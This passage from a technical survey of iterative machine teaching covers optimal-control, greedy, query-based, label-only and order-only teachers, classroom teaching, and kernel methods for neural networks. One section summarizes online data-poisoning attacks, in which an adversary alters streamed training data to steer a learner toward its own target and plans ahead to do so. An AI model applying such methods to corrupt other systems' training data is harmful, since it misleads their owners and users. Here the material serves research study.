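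The count of 1,499 examples is probably too low. Integrating Pontryagin's conditions accurately gives 1.516 units of time for the move from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and at a step size this small the discrete count should be within an example or so of 1,516. After 1,499 examples, the learner can't be closer to the target than about 0.008. A solver accepts a solution that meets every constraint to within a small tolerance, and errors of about 0.000005 per example could add up to that gap.

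At η = 0.4 the sequences are short enough to check by hand. For a learner starting at (0, 1), the table gives 3 examples and the plot gives 4. The inputs (0.89, −0.46), (0.68, −0.74) and (0.39, −0.92), each with label 1, bring the learner about as close to the target as three examples can. They leave it 0.003 away, so reaching the target exactly takes 4 examples.

The opposite error occurs from (0, 2.5), where the table has 5 examples and the plot has 4, which is enough. The inputs (0.50, −0.87), (0.64, −0.77) and (0.17, −0.98) with label 1 bring the learner to about (1.18, 0.22). The target is then 0.29 away, and a fourth example can move the learner up to 0.76 in that direction.

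IPOPT and Knitro are local solvers. They start from a guess and improve it until no small change helps, so a failure to find a sequence of length T doesn't prove that none exists. The risk is greatest where two routes lead to the target, like the two around the origin from (−2, 1) to (1, 0), which take about 258 and 326 examples at η = 0.01. With T = 290, a solver whose starting guess follows the longer route may well report failure, and the binary search would then try larger values of T. Knitro's results were similar to IPOPT's, but this is weak evidence if both solvers started from similar guesses.

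Starting guesses on both sides of the origin reduce this risk, and the teacher can compare the result with t_f/η. CNLP also uses IPOPT, so its t_f needs more than one starting guess too. Simulating the sequence on the learner catches errors that make it too short, because the simulation shows any remaining distance to the target that the solver's tolerance allowed.

### Drift

The simulation can also fail when every constraint looks satisfied, because small numerical errors accumulate along the way.

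For the least-squares learner, it is possible to say how fast they accumulate. Suppose the learner's actual parameters differ from the planned ones by δ. If the teacher presents the planned example anyway, the difference becomes

δ' = δ − η(x·δ)x.

As long as η‖x‖² is at most 2, δ' is no longer than δ, so past errors never grow and the final error is at most the sum of the errors made at each step. Rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ per step are harmless, since they add up to at most about 10⁻¹³ over 1,500 examples. The solver's tolerance matters much more, as the 1,499-example sequence suggests. If the teacher was wrong about the starting model, the planned examples shrink that error only along the directions of their inputs, so much of it remains at the end. With a neural network, an early error can grow.

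CNLP outputs a continuous input x(t), and Lessard and colleagues note that turning it into a list of examples is not trivial. If x(t) is sampled every η units of time and those inputs are presented in order, the learner takes straight steps where the planned path curves, so it ends slightly off the target, by a distance roughly proportional to η. The sampled inputs can still serve as the starting guess for NLP, which then has only a small error to remove.

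A feedback policy is a better remedy if the teacher can observe the learner. Solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation to find one takes a lot of computation, so Lessard and colleagues suggest, as future work, computing a reference path once with CNLP and then following it with model-predictive control. The teacher would plan several examples ahead from the learner's current state, present only the first, observe the result and plan again. Engineers have used the same combination to race 1:43 scale model cars.

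### Later work on teaching policies

The same three researchers, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, soon tried repeated planning on a related problem in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019). A learner receives a stream of random data, and the teacher can alter each item before the learner sees it but does not know which items will come next. At every step the teacher is penalized for the learner's distance from the target and for the size of the alteration, and later penalties count for less.

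In the simplest experiment, the learner tracked the centers of two clusters of numbers, starting from −2 and 2. The data would have moved the centers to −1 and 1, and the teacher wanted them at −3 and 3. Over 500 items, the total cost was as follows:

| Teacher | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No alteration | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Policy learned in advance by reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Replanning at every step, 100 items ahead | 1,265 |
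| Planning once with the whole stream known | 1,256 |

The greedy teacher fails here because a single altered item barely moves the learner at η = 0.01, so the immediate gain rarely justifies a large alteration. This is a different cause from the compressed direction. The planning teachers accept high costs early and recover them later. The cost of 1,256 is not a proven minimum, because the teacher that knew the whole stream also relied on IPOPT.

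How far ahead the teacher plans matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on ten tasks with real data. On seven of them, the teacher planned 80 items ahead and matched the teacher who knew the whole stream. On the other three, it could plan only 20 items ahead within the computing budget of 24 hours for 300 items, and the learned policy did better than it did. Replanning with a horizon of one item is the same as the greedy rule.

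*Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) also compares greedy, learned and fully informed policies for attacking learners trained by stochastic gradient descent, and notes that exact solutions exist only for simple cases.

Longer sequences and larger learners need a different simplification. In *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching*, Sen, Borkenhagen and colleagues (2020) looked for the best sequence of 10,000 words, chosen from a set of 1,000, for teaching a small neural network to pronounce English. There are 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ such sequences, too many to search, so they optimized two probability distributions over the words, one for the start of training and one for the end, and blended gradually from the first to the second. This reduces the search to 1,998 numbers. They then drew many sequences from the result and kept the best one. A network trained on the chosen sequence pronounced unseen words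 better than one trained on words drawn by their natural frequency. The length of the sequence was fixed in advance, so the method doesn't show how few examples would be enough.

Some learners that see random data allow a reduction similar to the two-dimensional plane. When the inputs are Gaussian and very high-dimensional, a few summary numbers describe the learner's progress almost exactly, so optimal control can work on those numbers alone. *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (2024) uses Pontryagin's conditions on these numbers to choose the task order and learning rate. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) uses the same method to order easy and hard examples, and finds that showing the easy ones first is optimal once the learning rate is properly adjusted.

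Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026), in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, use the same reduction for a learner that decides which items in a random stream are worth paying an expert to label. The learner's state is described by two numbers, the squared length of its parameters and their overlap with the true ones. One rule they study is myopic, minimizing only the current round's cost. If a label costs more than half as much as a mistake, this rule never selects an item for labeling, because a guess is wrong only half the time, even though early labels could prevent enough later mistakes to justify their cost. Schedules optimized over the whole training period reached lower final costs. Cui and colleagues caution that these schedules may not be the best possible because the optimization problem is not convex, although the schedules beat every alternative they tried.

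## Teachers with partial knowledge or restricted examples

The greedy rule and the solvers require a teacher that knows the learner's current parameters and can make or pick whole examples. A teacher outside the system often sees only the learner's predictions. It may also control only the labels or only the order of existing examples, or it may have to teach several learners with one sequence. Some of these restrictions have almost no effect on teaching, and others prevent the learner from reaching the target exactly.

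### Teaching from outputs alone

The greedy score combines an example's difficulty, ‖g‖², with its usefulness, (w − w*)·g. The gradient g is βx, and β depends only on the label and the learner's prediction, so a teacher who sees the prediction can compute the difficulty. Usefulness requires the parameters themselves. In their 2017 paper, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a bound that needs only predictions. A convex loss never falls below its tangents, so

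(w − w*)·g ≥ ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*),

where ℓ(w) is the loss of model w on the example. They call a teacher who scores examples with the right-hand side a surrogate teacher. Because the bound never exceeds the true usefulness, the surrogate score never overstates the progress an example will make.

For squared loss, the bound falls short of the usefulness by half the squared difference between the two models' predictions. If the labels are truthful, the bound is half the usefulness. With inputs of length 1 and a step size below 1, the surrogate teacher picks the example with the largest error, as the greedy teacher does, even though it can't see w.

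The bound can be looser for hinge loss. A learner that starts at zero has a loss of 1 on every example, so the bound is 1 for every example that the target scores at 1 or more on the correct side. If the target's score is 10, the true usefulness is 10, but the surrogate teacher gets the same bound as for an example with a score of 1. Liu and colleagues found that the surrogate teacher did poorly with support vector machines when the teacher and the learner described examples by different features, and they suspected that a loose bound was the cause.

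The surrogate teacher also needs the learner's prediction for every candidate before each step. With a pool of 2,000 examples, that is 2,000 queries for each example taught. The imitation teacher, from the same paper, needs only one. It keeps its own linear model v and adjusts it to match the learner's output on the example it has just presented:

v' = v − η_v(v·x − learner's output)x,

where η_v is the imitation's own step size. It then picks the next example by the greedy rule, with v in place of w. This is a least-squares update that uses the learner's output as the label. The copy therefore improves only along the inputs the teacher has presented, and a greedy teacher with a small step size often presents long runs of similar ones.

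When the teacher and the learner used different features, the imitation teacher still beat random examples on all three linear models. On the MNIST digits, it came close to the teacher with full knowledge. Liu and colleagues also taught the last layer of a network with six convolutional layers, using the last layers of networks with nine and twelve as targets. Both teachers again beat random examples, although the features of two such networks need not map one-to-one.

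### Querying the learner

A teacher can recover a linear learner's whole model from a few exact predictions. The active teacher, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2018, queries the learner, uses its predictions to reconstruct a virtual learner in the teacher's own features, and applies the greedy rule to this copy.

Suppose a linear map G turns the teacher's description x of an example into the learner's description Gx. The learner predicts w·Gx, which equals (Gᵀw)·x, so to the teacher it behaves like a linear model with weights v = Gᵀw, even if the teacher knows nothing about G. The vector v has d entries, one for each feature the teacher uses, and the number of queries needed to recover it depends on what the learner returns.

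| Learner's answer | Queries for one reading of v |
|---|---|
| The prediction, or a probability computed from it | d |
| The prediction if positive, otherwise zero | 2d |
| Yes or no | Order d², times logarithmic factors, with the norm of v already known |

Each exact answer gives a linear equation in v, so d independent queries determine it. A probability works equally well because the teacher can invert the logistic function. For example, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a prediction of 0.85. If the learner replaces negative predictions with zero, the teacher queries both x and −x, and one of the two answers gives the value.

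A yes-or-no answer reveals only the sign of the prediction. In two dimensions, the direction of v is an angle, and each well-chosen query halves the range of possible angles, so nine queries narrow it from 360 degrees to less than one. The d² comes from the active-learning algorithm that Liu and colleagues use to pick informative queries in higher dimensions.

A teacher that can make up any query should need fewer queries. It can find the sign of each coordinate of v, find the largest coordinate by comparing them in pairs, and then find the ratio of every other coordinate to the largest by binary search. With 24 features and ratios accurate to 0.001, this takes 24 + 23 + 23 × 10 = 277 queries, while d² alone is 576. The count grows roughly in proportion to d.

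The teacher can't learn the norm of v from the signs of the learner's answers, because doubling v changes none of them. The 2018 paper therefore assumes that the teacher knows the norm. A teacher who knows the step size η could instead measure the norm by teaching one example at right angles to v and checking how far v turns, since the same step turns a short vector more than a long one. The queries must be precise, because a logistic learner with norm 1 and η = 0.01 turns by only about 0.29 degrees when the input has length 1.

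### One exam or many

Liu and colleagues call a round of queries an exam. Whether the teacher needs more than one depends on how the learner's update looks in the teacher's features:

v' = v − ηβGᵀGx.

If G preserves lengths and angles, GᵀG is the identity matrix and v follows the ordinary update rule. The teacher can then examine the learner once and apply every update to its own copy. Otherwise, GᵀG distorts each step in a way the teacher can't predict, so the teacher needs an exam before every example. With 20 features and 459 examples, that means 9,180 queries instead of 20. One result in the paper gives the number of queries as order d because every exam can use the same queries, but the learner changes between exams and must answer them again.

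The teacher can stop examining the learner sooner than the paper suggests. Each exact before-and-after comparison shows how GᵀG transforms one input. After 20 linearly independent inputs, the teacher knows the entire matrix and can predict every later step. This takes 21 exams, or 420 queries, in total.

Distortion also slows teaching. If GᵀG shrinks one direction to a tenth, then with η = 0.01 and truthful examples of length 1, a gap in that direction closes by 0.1% per example instead of 1%. Reducing the gap to 1% of its starting value takes 4,603 examples instead of 459, however well the teacher knows v.

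An inexact exam limits how close the learner can get to the target. The printed proof for the single exam assumes that the learner and its copy receive identical updates, which is true only if the exam was exact. For least squares, the drift calculation in the previous section repairs the proof by showing that the gap between the two never grows as long as η‖x‖² is at most 2. But the gap may not shrink much either, so the learner can finish about as far from the target as the exam was off. If the teacher instead gives a less demanding but less accurate exam before every example, and the error in the estimates falls only as 1/t² after t examples, the guaranteed number of teaching examples grows as 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

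The teacher can find the step size the same way. It examines the learner, presents one random example, examines the learner again, and divides the change in the parameters by the gradient. Liu and colleagues count 2m + 1 interactions, where m is the number of queries in one exam. If the features are shared, the learner's predictions on that example before and after the update are enough. The learner at (0, 1) from the first section predicts −0.8 for the input (0.6, −0.8). After one update with label 1, it predicts −0.62. The update reduced the error of 1.8 by 0.18, so η is 0.1.

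In experiments with 50 features, the active teacher's learner made no progress during the exam, then improved as fast as if the teacher had seen its parameters. With yes-or-no answers, the active teacher nearly matched the fully informed one and was much faster than random examples. However, the plots do not count the queries, and this teacher examined the learner before every example. Since d² is 2,500 here, the queries probably far outnumbered the teaching examples.

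The 2018 paper does not resolve the case of a teacher who has a rescalable pool and gets only yes-or-no answers. This teacher can't refine its estimate of v indefinitely. Lengthening an input doesn't change the sign of the prediction, and flipping it only reverses the answer, so a pool of 100 inputs yields at most 100 bits about the current learner. Some answers change as the learner moves, and the timing of those changes gives the teacher more information, so it may still be able to succeed. The paper's experiments avoid the problem by letting the teacher make up new queries even when its teaching examples come from a pool.

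### A learner that forgets

A single exam works because the learner's later updates are predictable. Liu and colleagues also studied a learner that forgets, modeled by adding a random deviation to the parameters after every update. They compare the active teacher with a lazy teacher, which examines the learner once at the start and then relies on a copy that does not forget.

Suppose a learner has 20 parameters, starts at distance 1 from the target and uses η = 0.01, and each deviation has a standard deviation of 0.001 per parameter. The lazy teacher aims every input along the original gap, so it never corrects deviations at right angles to that gap, and they accumulate. After 459 truthful examples, the learner is about 0.09 from the target, compared with 0.01 if it didn't forget. After 10,000 examples, it is about 0.44 away. A teacher who reads the parameters exactly before each example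 can re-aim every time, and its learner settles about 0.03 from the target.

According to the paper's appendix, the active teacher makes the forgetting learner exponentially teachable. The teacher could then reach any accuracy, which can't be right if the deviations stay the same size. Even a teacher who could finish in one step would leave the learner off by the latest deviation, about 0.0045 in this example. Observing the learner lets the teacher keep errors from accumulating, but the teacher can't correct a deviation that comes after the last example.

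In an experiment on telling the digits 7 and 9 apart, the lazy teacher matched the fully informed one when the learner did not forget. Forgetting greatly slowed learning with the lazy teacher, but the learner still learned much faster from the active teacher than from random examples.

All these teachers rely on the learner applying its rule to each example without considering that someone chose it. A learner can instead learn from that choice. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of how people correct image-segmentation models, describes learners that compare the chosen example with labeled alternatives the teacher passed over. According to the review, the benefit can disappear if the learner's model of the teacher is wrong. Such a learner would also behave differently from the copy in an active teacher's calculations.

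### Choosing only the labels

In label synthesis teaching, the 2021 method of Liu and colleagues, the greedy label for least squares is the mixture of two predictions given earlier. It can also take the form

y = p + (p* − p)/(η‖x‖²),

where p is the learner's prediction and p* is the target's. At η = 0.01 and inputs of length 1, if the learner predicts 0.2 and the target 0.3, the teacher writes 10.2, which is 100 times as far from the learner's prediction as the truth is.

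For each example, this teacher uses only one prediction from the learner, the true label, the step size and the length of the input. It needs neither w nor w*, and it makes one query per example instead of d. The 2021 paper proves more generally that the exponential rate holds even if the teacher doesn't know the target's parameters, provided that the target fits every example and each label sufficiently lowers the loss on its own example.

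Labels like 10.2 may not be allowed, so the paper also considers teachers whose labels must stay within a distance r of the learner's prediction or of the true label. The table shows how much a limit around the prediction slows teaching when the distance to the target must fall from 1 to 0.01, with 20 parameters, η = 0.01 and random inputs of length 1. The first and last counts are the ones given earlier for random inputs. The middle two are approximate and come from averaging the update over such inputs.

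| Limit on the label | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Truthful | about 9,250 |
| Within 0.5 of the prediction | roughly 1,200 |
| Within 2 of the prediction | roughly 400 |
| None | about 180 |

Even a tight limit preserves most of the gain, because a true label moves the learner less as the learner improves. At distance 0.1, the true label typically differs from the prediction by about 0.022. A label that differs by 0.5 moves the learner more than 20 times as far without overshooting.

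The regression experiments in the 2021 paper support the same conclusion, though the paper reports them as curves and does not count the examples saved. Looser limits generally led to faster convergence. With r = 2, random inputs with chosen labels beat the 2017 greedy teacher, which chooses examples from a pool. A mixed teacher, which first picks the best example and then its best label, was faster than either method alone.

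In classification with logistic loss and labels of 1 or −1, the learner's prediction fixes the step length for each label, so the teacher can only choose which way the learner moves along x. When η is small, the best label is 1 if the target's score w*·x is higher than the learner's and −1 if it is lower. This label can contradict the target's own classification. For example, if the learner scores an input at 3 and the target scores it at 1, the teacher should label it −1 to lower the learner's score, even though the target classifies it as 1.

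Liu and colleagues noticed that, on artificial data, a straight boundary could always separate the teacher's two classes. The rule also explains this pattern, because the labels depend only on the sign of (w* − w)·x, so the boundary perpendicular to w* − w separates them. On handwritten 3s and 5s, most of the digits the teacher relabeled were ones that people also find ambiguous.

With hard labels, the steps don't shrink near the target, so the learner ends up jittering around it at a distance roughly proportional to η. The paper also allows soft labels, which can be any probability between 0 and 1. The step is then proportional to the difference between the learner's probability and the label, so the teacher can make it as small as necessary and the jitter disappears.

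On the 3s and 5s, every kind of label teacher beat random examples with their true labels. The unrestricted label teacher did about as well as the greedy teacher that selects examples, and the mixed teacher did best. Liu and colleagues also trained policies that choose labels by planning several steps ahead. Planning 100 steps ahead was only marginally better than planning 20. The teachers that select examples needed the fewest updates, but the label teachers took less wall-clock time because they didn't have to scan the pool.

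### Choosing only the order

A teacher may have no influence over the data except the order in which the learner sees it. Suppose two examples have inputs x₁ and x₂, and let e₁ and e₂ be the amounts by which their labels exceed the learner's predictions before either update. For the least-squares learner, presenting the first example before the second instead of after it changes the final model by

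η²(x₁·x₂)(e₂x₁ − e₁x₂).

The order of the examples doesn't matter if their inputs are orthogonal. Otherwise, swapping two examples has an O(η²) effect, while replacing one has an O(η) effect. A dataset of n examples has about n²/2 pairs, so reordering the whole dataset can have an effect of roughly (nη)². Reordering therefore has a large effect only if one pass through the data moves the learner a long way.

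A teacher that can only reorder a fixed set of examples has the most influence when their labels conflict. Suppose a learner has one parameter that starts at 0, and the set contains 100 examples with input 1 and label 1 and 100 with input 1 and label −1. Every example is genuine and appears exactly once. At η = 0.01, a random order typically leaves the parameter within about 0.03 of zero. Presenting all the −1 labels first takes it to 0.40, and the reverse order takes it to −0.40. At η = 0.001, these two orders move the parameter only 0.009 from zero.

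A teacher restricted to truthful labels has less control over the learner. Suppose the data consist of 100 copies each of the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the learning rate η is 0.01, and the initial gap between the learner and the target is (1, 0). Presenting all the copies of (1, 0) first leaves the learner at a distance of 0.30 from the target. Presenting them last leaves it at 0.42, and a shuffled order leaves it at about 0.35.

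No order of examples is best for every starting point. Each truthful example shrinks the gap between the learner's model and the target by a fixed factor along that example's input. The product of these factors determines how much any region of possible gaps shrinks in volume, and it is the same in every order. So if one order brings some starting models closer to the target than another order does, it must leave other starting models farther away. A teacher who controls only the order of truthful data can therefore gain only by knowing where the learner starts.

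### One sequence for a whole class

*Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Yeo, Kamalaruban et al., 2019) studies a teacher who must give the same examples to N learners. The learners minimize squared loss but have different starting models and step sizes, and the teacher labels truthfully. Teaching them one at a time takes on the order of N log(1/ε) examples, while a shared sequence takes on the order of k log(1/ε), where k is the number of independent directions among the learners' gaps to the target model. The number k is never larger than N or the number of parameters d.

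By the formula for a single truthful step, an input of length γ in direction u reduces learner j's squared distance to the target by α_j(e_j·u)², where e_j is the learner's gap and α_j = η_jγ²(2 − η_jγ²). The teacher chooses the direction with the largest reduction averaged over the learners. For k perpendicular directions whose span contains every gap, these average reductions add up to the average of α_j‖e_j‖², so the best direction achieves at least 1/k of that total. If α is the smallest of the α_j, each example therefore multiplies the average squared distance by at most 1 − α/k.

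With 300 learners, 25 parameters, η = 0.01 and inputs of length 1, cutting a learner's distance from the target to 1% of its starting value takes 459 examples, or 137,700 in total if the teacher works with each learner separately. The guarantee for one sequence shared by all the learners is about 11,600 examples, so the teacher presents about a twelfth as many, but each learner processes about 25 times as many.

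When the learners' gaps fill all 25 directions evenly, the guaranteed rate of 1 − α/25 is exactly the average rate for random truthful inputs spread over those directions. A class teacher does better than random inputs when the learners have similar or exactly opposite gaps, since a truthful example helps learners on both sides of the target.

No choice of labels can avoid the dependence on k. If two learners have the same step size, the difference between their models follows the drift formula from the previous section, which does not include the label. An exaggerated label can send one learner straight to the target, but it can push the other away and does not help bring the two together. With η = 0.01 and inputs of length at most 1, their difference shrinks by at most 1% per example. Two learners that start 1 apart therefore need at least 390 examples to both get within 0.01 of the same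 target, and they can never both reach it exactly. If k learners each start a distance of 1 from one other learner, in k perpendicular directions, the volume spanned by these differences also shrinks by at most 1% per example, and the bound becomes about 389k examples.

This bound also applies to a single learner whose starting model the teacher doesn't know. If the teacher can't query the learner, its sequence has to work for every starting model the teacher considers possible, just as if it were teaching a class.

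When learners have different step sizes, a long input can help a slow learner but make a fast one overshoot. Yeo and colleagues show that their best choice of input length is safe whenever the largest step size is at most twice the smallest, which suggests splitting the class into groups that meet this condition. They weigh the total number of examples the teacher presents against the average number each learner needs. Teaching everyone in one class minimizes the teacher's total, while individual teaching minimizes the learners' average.

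In a simulated class of 300 learners with 25 parameters, splitting the learners into groups by step size increased the teacher's effort when the step sizes were similar and reduced it when they varied widely, compared with teaching everyone together. Each learner consistently needed fewer examples with the split.

They also prove that the method tolerates errors in the teacher's knowledge of the learners' parameters, but the allowed error is tiny. With 25 parameters, equal step sizes and models of norm at most 1, reducing the typical distance to the target to 0.01 requires the teacher to know each learner's parameters to within about 0.000001. In their simulations, the method tolerated larger errors. These increased the number of examples, but the total stayed well below what individual teaching needed without any error.

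## Neural networks and language models

The exact results so far concern learners whose prediction is the product w·x. A neural network passes the input through several layers of parameters, and most of the earlier arguments fail even for the smallest one. That network has two parameters, a and b, and predicts abx for a single number x. With squared loss and error e = y − abx, its update is

a' = a + ηexb, b' = b + ηexa.

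### One function, many parameter settings

The settings (1, 0.1) and (0.316, 0.316) both predict 0.1x, as does any other pair whose product is 0.1. Larger networks have many more equivalent settings. If a network has 100 units in its middle layer, swapping two of them along with their connections leaves its predictions unchanged, so the units can be ordered in more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways without changing the function.

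A teacher therefore has to decide whether the target is a list of parameters or a function. For the two-parameter network, squaring and subtracting the updates gives

a'² − b'² = (a² − b²)(1 − (ηex)²).

Under gradient flow the last factor becomes 1, so no example can change a² − b². A learner that starts at (1, 0.1) can learn to predict 0.5x, but it ends at about (1.095, 0.457). It can never reach (0.707, 0.707), which gives the same predictions.

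The starting parameters also affect how long it takes to teach the same function. The slope ab grows at the rate ex(a² + b²), so a network with larger parameters learns faster. When inputs and labels are at most 1 in absolute value, the fastest way to raise the slope from 0.1 to 0.5 is to keep presenting x = 1 with label 1. This takes 1.10 units of time from (0.316, 0.316) and 0.50 units from (1, 0.1). At η = 0.01, the first learner needs about 110 examples and the second about 50, although both make the same predictions at the start.

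### Fewer directions to push in

Each gradient step moves a linear learner's weights along the input vector, so a teacher who can choose any input can push them in any direction. A neural network's weights move along the gradient of its output with respect to those weights. This gradient depends on every layer, and the teacher has only limited control over it through the input.

A network with 784 input pixels, 100 hidden units and ten outputs has 79,510 parameters, but one example contains only 794 numbers (784 pixel values and ten label values). The models the network can reach in one step therefore form a set of at most 794 dimensions. A sequence of 100 examples contains 79,400 numbers, too few to cover a region of 79,510 dimensions, so almost every list of target parameters requires at least 101 examples. For a linear learner, the same count gives a lower bound of one example.

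This bound is probably far too low, and it applies only when the learner must reach the target parameters exactly. No exact minimum teaching time is known for a network of practical size, whether the target is its parameters or its function.

The theorem that a fastest path lies in a plane also fails, because the teacher can't keep the network's steps inside the plane spanned by its starting and target parameters. Pontryagin's conditions still hold for smooth networks, but the co-state has one entry per parameter and the problem no longer reduces to a search over one angle.

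### Teaching a function

One way around the duplicate parameters is to describe the learner by its predictions. Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. If a small step on the example x changes the parameters by −ηβg(x), the prediction at another input z changes by about

−ηβ g(z)·g(x).

The product g(z)·g(x) is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a lesson at x affects the prediction at z. For the two-parameter network, it equals (a² + b²)xz.

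*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three difficulties with the neural tangent kernel: it depends on all the parameters, changes during training, and inherits randomness from the network's starting point. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel becomes fixed and training follows a simple equation, but nothing that happens inside the network then affects how its predictions evolve. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the theory assumes infinitesimal steps and parameters that hardly move from their starting values.

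Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied a learner for which the kernel is fixed by definition. (The first author, Chen Zhang, is not the Zhang who worked with Lessard and Zhu.) The learner is a function h, and the target is another function h*. Each example (x, y) updates the whole function by functional gradient descent:

h'(z) = h(z) − ηβK(x, z) for every z.

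Here K is the kernel and β is again the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. The teacher doesn't need to know the step size or the loss, but it has to see the learner's current function. It greedily presents the point where h and h* differ most, with the label h*(x).

For squared loss, β is the gap E(x) = h(x) − h*(x). If the gap is 2 at x and 1 at z, with η = 0.1, K(x, x) = 1 and K(x, z) = 0.5, an example at x reduces the gaps to 1.8 and 0.9. The squared distance between learner and target, measured in the norm that belongs to the kernel, falls by

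η(2 − ηK(x, x))E(x)².

A teacher with truthful labels therefore makes the best single step by presenting the example with the largest gap, provided that K(x, x) is the same for every x and the step size is small enough to make this reduction positive. When K(x, z) = x·z, the formula becomes the one for the truthful least-squares learner.

### How fast the function converges

Adding up these reductions shows that, if K(x, x) = 1 and the squared distance starts at D, the squared gaps of the examples presented during the first t steps sum to at most D/(η(2 − η)). At least one of these squared gaps is therefore no larger than D/(η(2 − η)t). A greedy teacher always presents the example with the largest gap, so at that step every squared gap is within this bound. For D = 1 and η = 0.1, the largest gap must be 0.1 or less at some point in the first 527 examples. For a random teacher, the same bound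 covers only the points it drew.

This guarantee is much weaker than the exponential theorem for linear learners, which requires an input that points along the gap. Here the teacher can only add multiples of single kernel functions K(x, ·), and all of these can be nearly perpendicular to the gap if it oscillates rapidly. With the common kernels, which have infinite-dimensional function spaces, a step is not guaranteed to remove any fixed percentage of the distance.

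The paper by Zhang and colleagues claims that a greedy teacher needs fewer examples than a random one, but the claim rests on an inverted formula. Their bound for the random teacher is on the order of N = 2L₀/(ηε) examples, where L₀ is the starting loss and ε is the required accuracy. For the greedy teacher they give ψ(N), where ψ(t) is the sum of t ratios, each at most 1, of the random teacher's progress to the greedy teacher's. Their convergence theorem requires ψ(t) to reach N, so the count should be ψ⁻¹(N). If N is 1,000 and every ratio is one half, the printed formula gives 500 examples and the corrected one gives 2,000. The corrected bound is looser than the random teacher's, so it doesn't show that greedy teaching is faster. Both are upper bounds on teaching time, not minimum times.

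Their proof also tracks the loss, which is less reliable than the distance because an example that reduces the loss at one point can raise it at others.

The experiments give better evidence for the greedy teacher. In one, the learner started with a bell curve centered at −10 and had to learn a two-peaked curve with centers at −2 and 2, which barely overlaps the first. In another, the learner treated a picture as a function from pixel location to brightness and had to turn a handwritten 8 into a 0. The greedy teacher reduced the loss much faster than the random one. The learner fell short of the target when the teacher could use only 80% of the pixels, and also when a letter O replaced the 0 in about a fifth of the lessons. The learner also learned a picture of a cheetah from a blank start faster with the greedy teacher. The paper reports these results as curves and images and doesn't count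 the steps saved.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) extended the method in *Nonparametric Teaching for Multiple Learners* to several learners with different targets, such as the red, green and blue channels of one image. Each learner receives its own example at every step. They report a significant speedup over teaching the learners one after another, but part of it comes from counting rounds instead of examples. Teaching three channels at once takes a third as many rounds but can use the same total number of examples.

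In a second version, the teacher can also replace each learner's function with a weighted mixture of all the learners' functions before the next example. The weights for each learner add up to 1, and the teacher chooses them to bring the mixture as close as possible to that learner's target. If a learner's target is the average of two current functions, mixing reaches it without any examples. Mixing gives the teacher more power than choosing examples does, so its effect doesn't count toward the minimum teaching time as defined here.

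### Savings on real networks

Three later papers apply the largest-gap rule to networks. Each argues that the network's changing kernel converges to a fixed one as training time goes to infinity, so that teaching a network resembles teaching a function. The two-parameter network shows the weakness of this argument, because its final kernel depends on its starting parameters as well as the function it learns. As its slope rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the factor a² + b² in its kernel grows from 0.2 to 1.0 if it starts at (0.316, 0.316), and from 1.01 to 1.41 if it starts at (1, 0.1). Convergence in infinite time also implies little about the early steps, which are the ones a teacher wants to save. The practical case for the method therefore depends on measured results.

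The learner in *Nonparametric Teaching of Implicit Neural Representations* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is a network that memorizes one signal, such as an image, by mapping each pixel's location to its value. In *Nonparametric Teaching for Graph Property Learners* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2025), the learner is a graph convolutional network, in which each node collects information from its neighbors. One of its tasks is to predict chemical properties of molecules. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* covers a vision model trained from scratch and three language models of about 7 billion parameters.

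| Learner and task | Ordinary training | With the teacher | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal network, audio | 23.05 s | 15.76 s | 31.6% |
| Signal network, images | 345 s | 211 s | 38.9% |
| Signal network, one very large image | 16,780 s | 11,870 s | 29.3% |
| Signal network, 3D shapes | 144.6 s | 93.2 s | 35.5% |
| Graph network, molecules, regression | 33,034 s | 20,935 s | 36.6% |
| Graph network, molecules, classification | 130,191 s | 80,465 s | 38.2% |
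| Graph network, synthetic graphs, regression | 3,345 s | 2,309 s | 31.0% |
| Graph network, synthetic graphs, classification | 11,662 s | 6,146 s | 47.3% |
| Vision model, training from scratch | 1,234 min | 980 min | 20.6% |
| Language models, fine-tuning, average of three | 226 min | 198 min | 12.4% |

The figure for language models is an average calculated from the times printed in the paper, which gives 13.01% in one place and 12.78% in another. Quality generally stayed about the same or improved slightly. According to the paper's table, the three fine-tuned models scored between 0.5 and 2.5 points higher on grade-school math problems with the teacher, though one scored slightly lower on a test of conversation.

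These are savings in computing time, not in the number of examples, and they depend heavily on how often the teacher reselects examples, because finding the largest gaps requires running the whole dataset through the network. In the image experiments, the teacher that did this at every step took 468 seconds, longer than the 345 seconds of ordinary training. The fastest teacher took 211 seconds. It started with a small share of the pixels, then increased that share and reselected less often as training went on. Zhang and colleagues chose this schedule by comparing several on the same kind of images that produced the 38.9% saving, so that figure may be somewhat too high. The other signals are a fairer test of the schedule.

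When the teacher used a fixed 20% of the pixels in a well-known test photograph, it concentrated on sharp edges and left visible flaws in the flat background. The flaws disappeared when the share of pixels grew toward 100%.

The graph experiments compared two ways of selecting data. Choosing whole batches with the largest average gap saved 31% to 47% of the time, and all the figures in the table come from this method. Choosing individual graphs within each batch saved less, 26% to 33%, partly because the selection itself took longer. Presenting less data also reduces computing, so a comparison with full training can't show how much of the saving comes from choosing well.

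The vision experiments separate the effect of using less data from the effect of choosing which data to use. On one schedule, training took 966 minutes with random subsets and 995 with subsets chosen to favor large gaps, compared with 1,234 for full training. Nearly all the time saved therefore came from using less data. Choosing the subsets preserved quality, with image recognition accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 88.6% for random subsets and 92.2% for full training. When the teacher instead reselected at a fixed interval, training took about 1,300 minutes, longer than without a teacher, but most quality scores improved.

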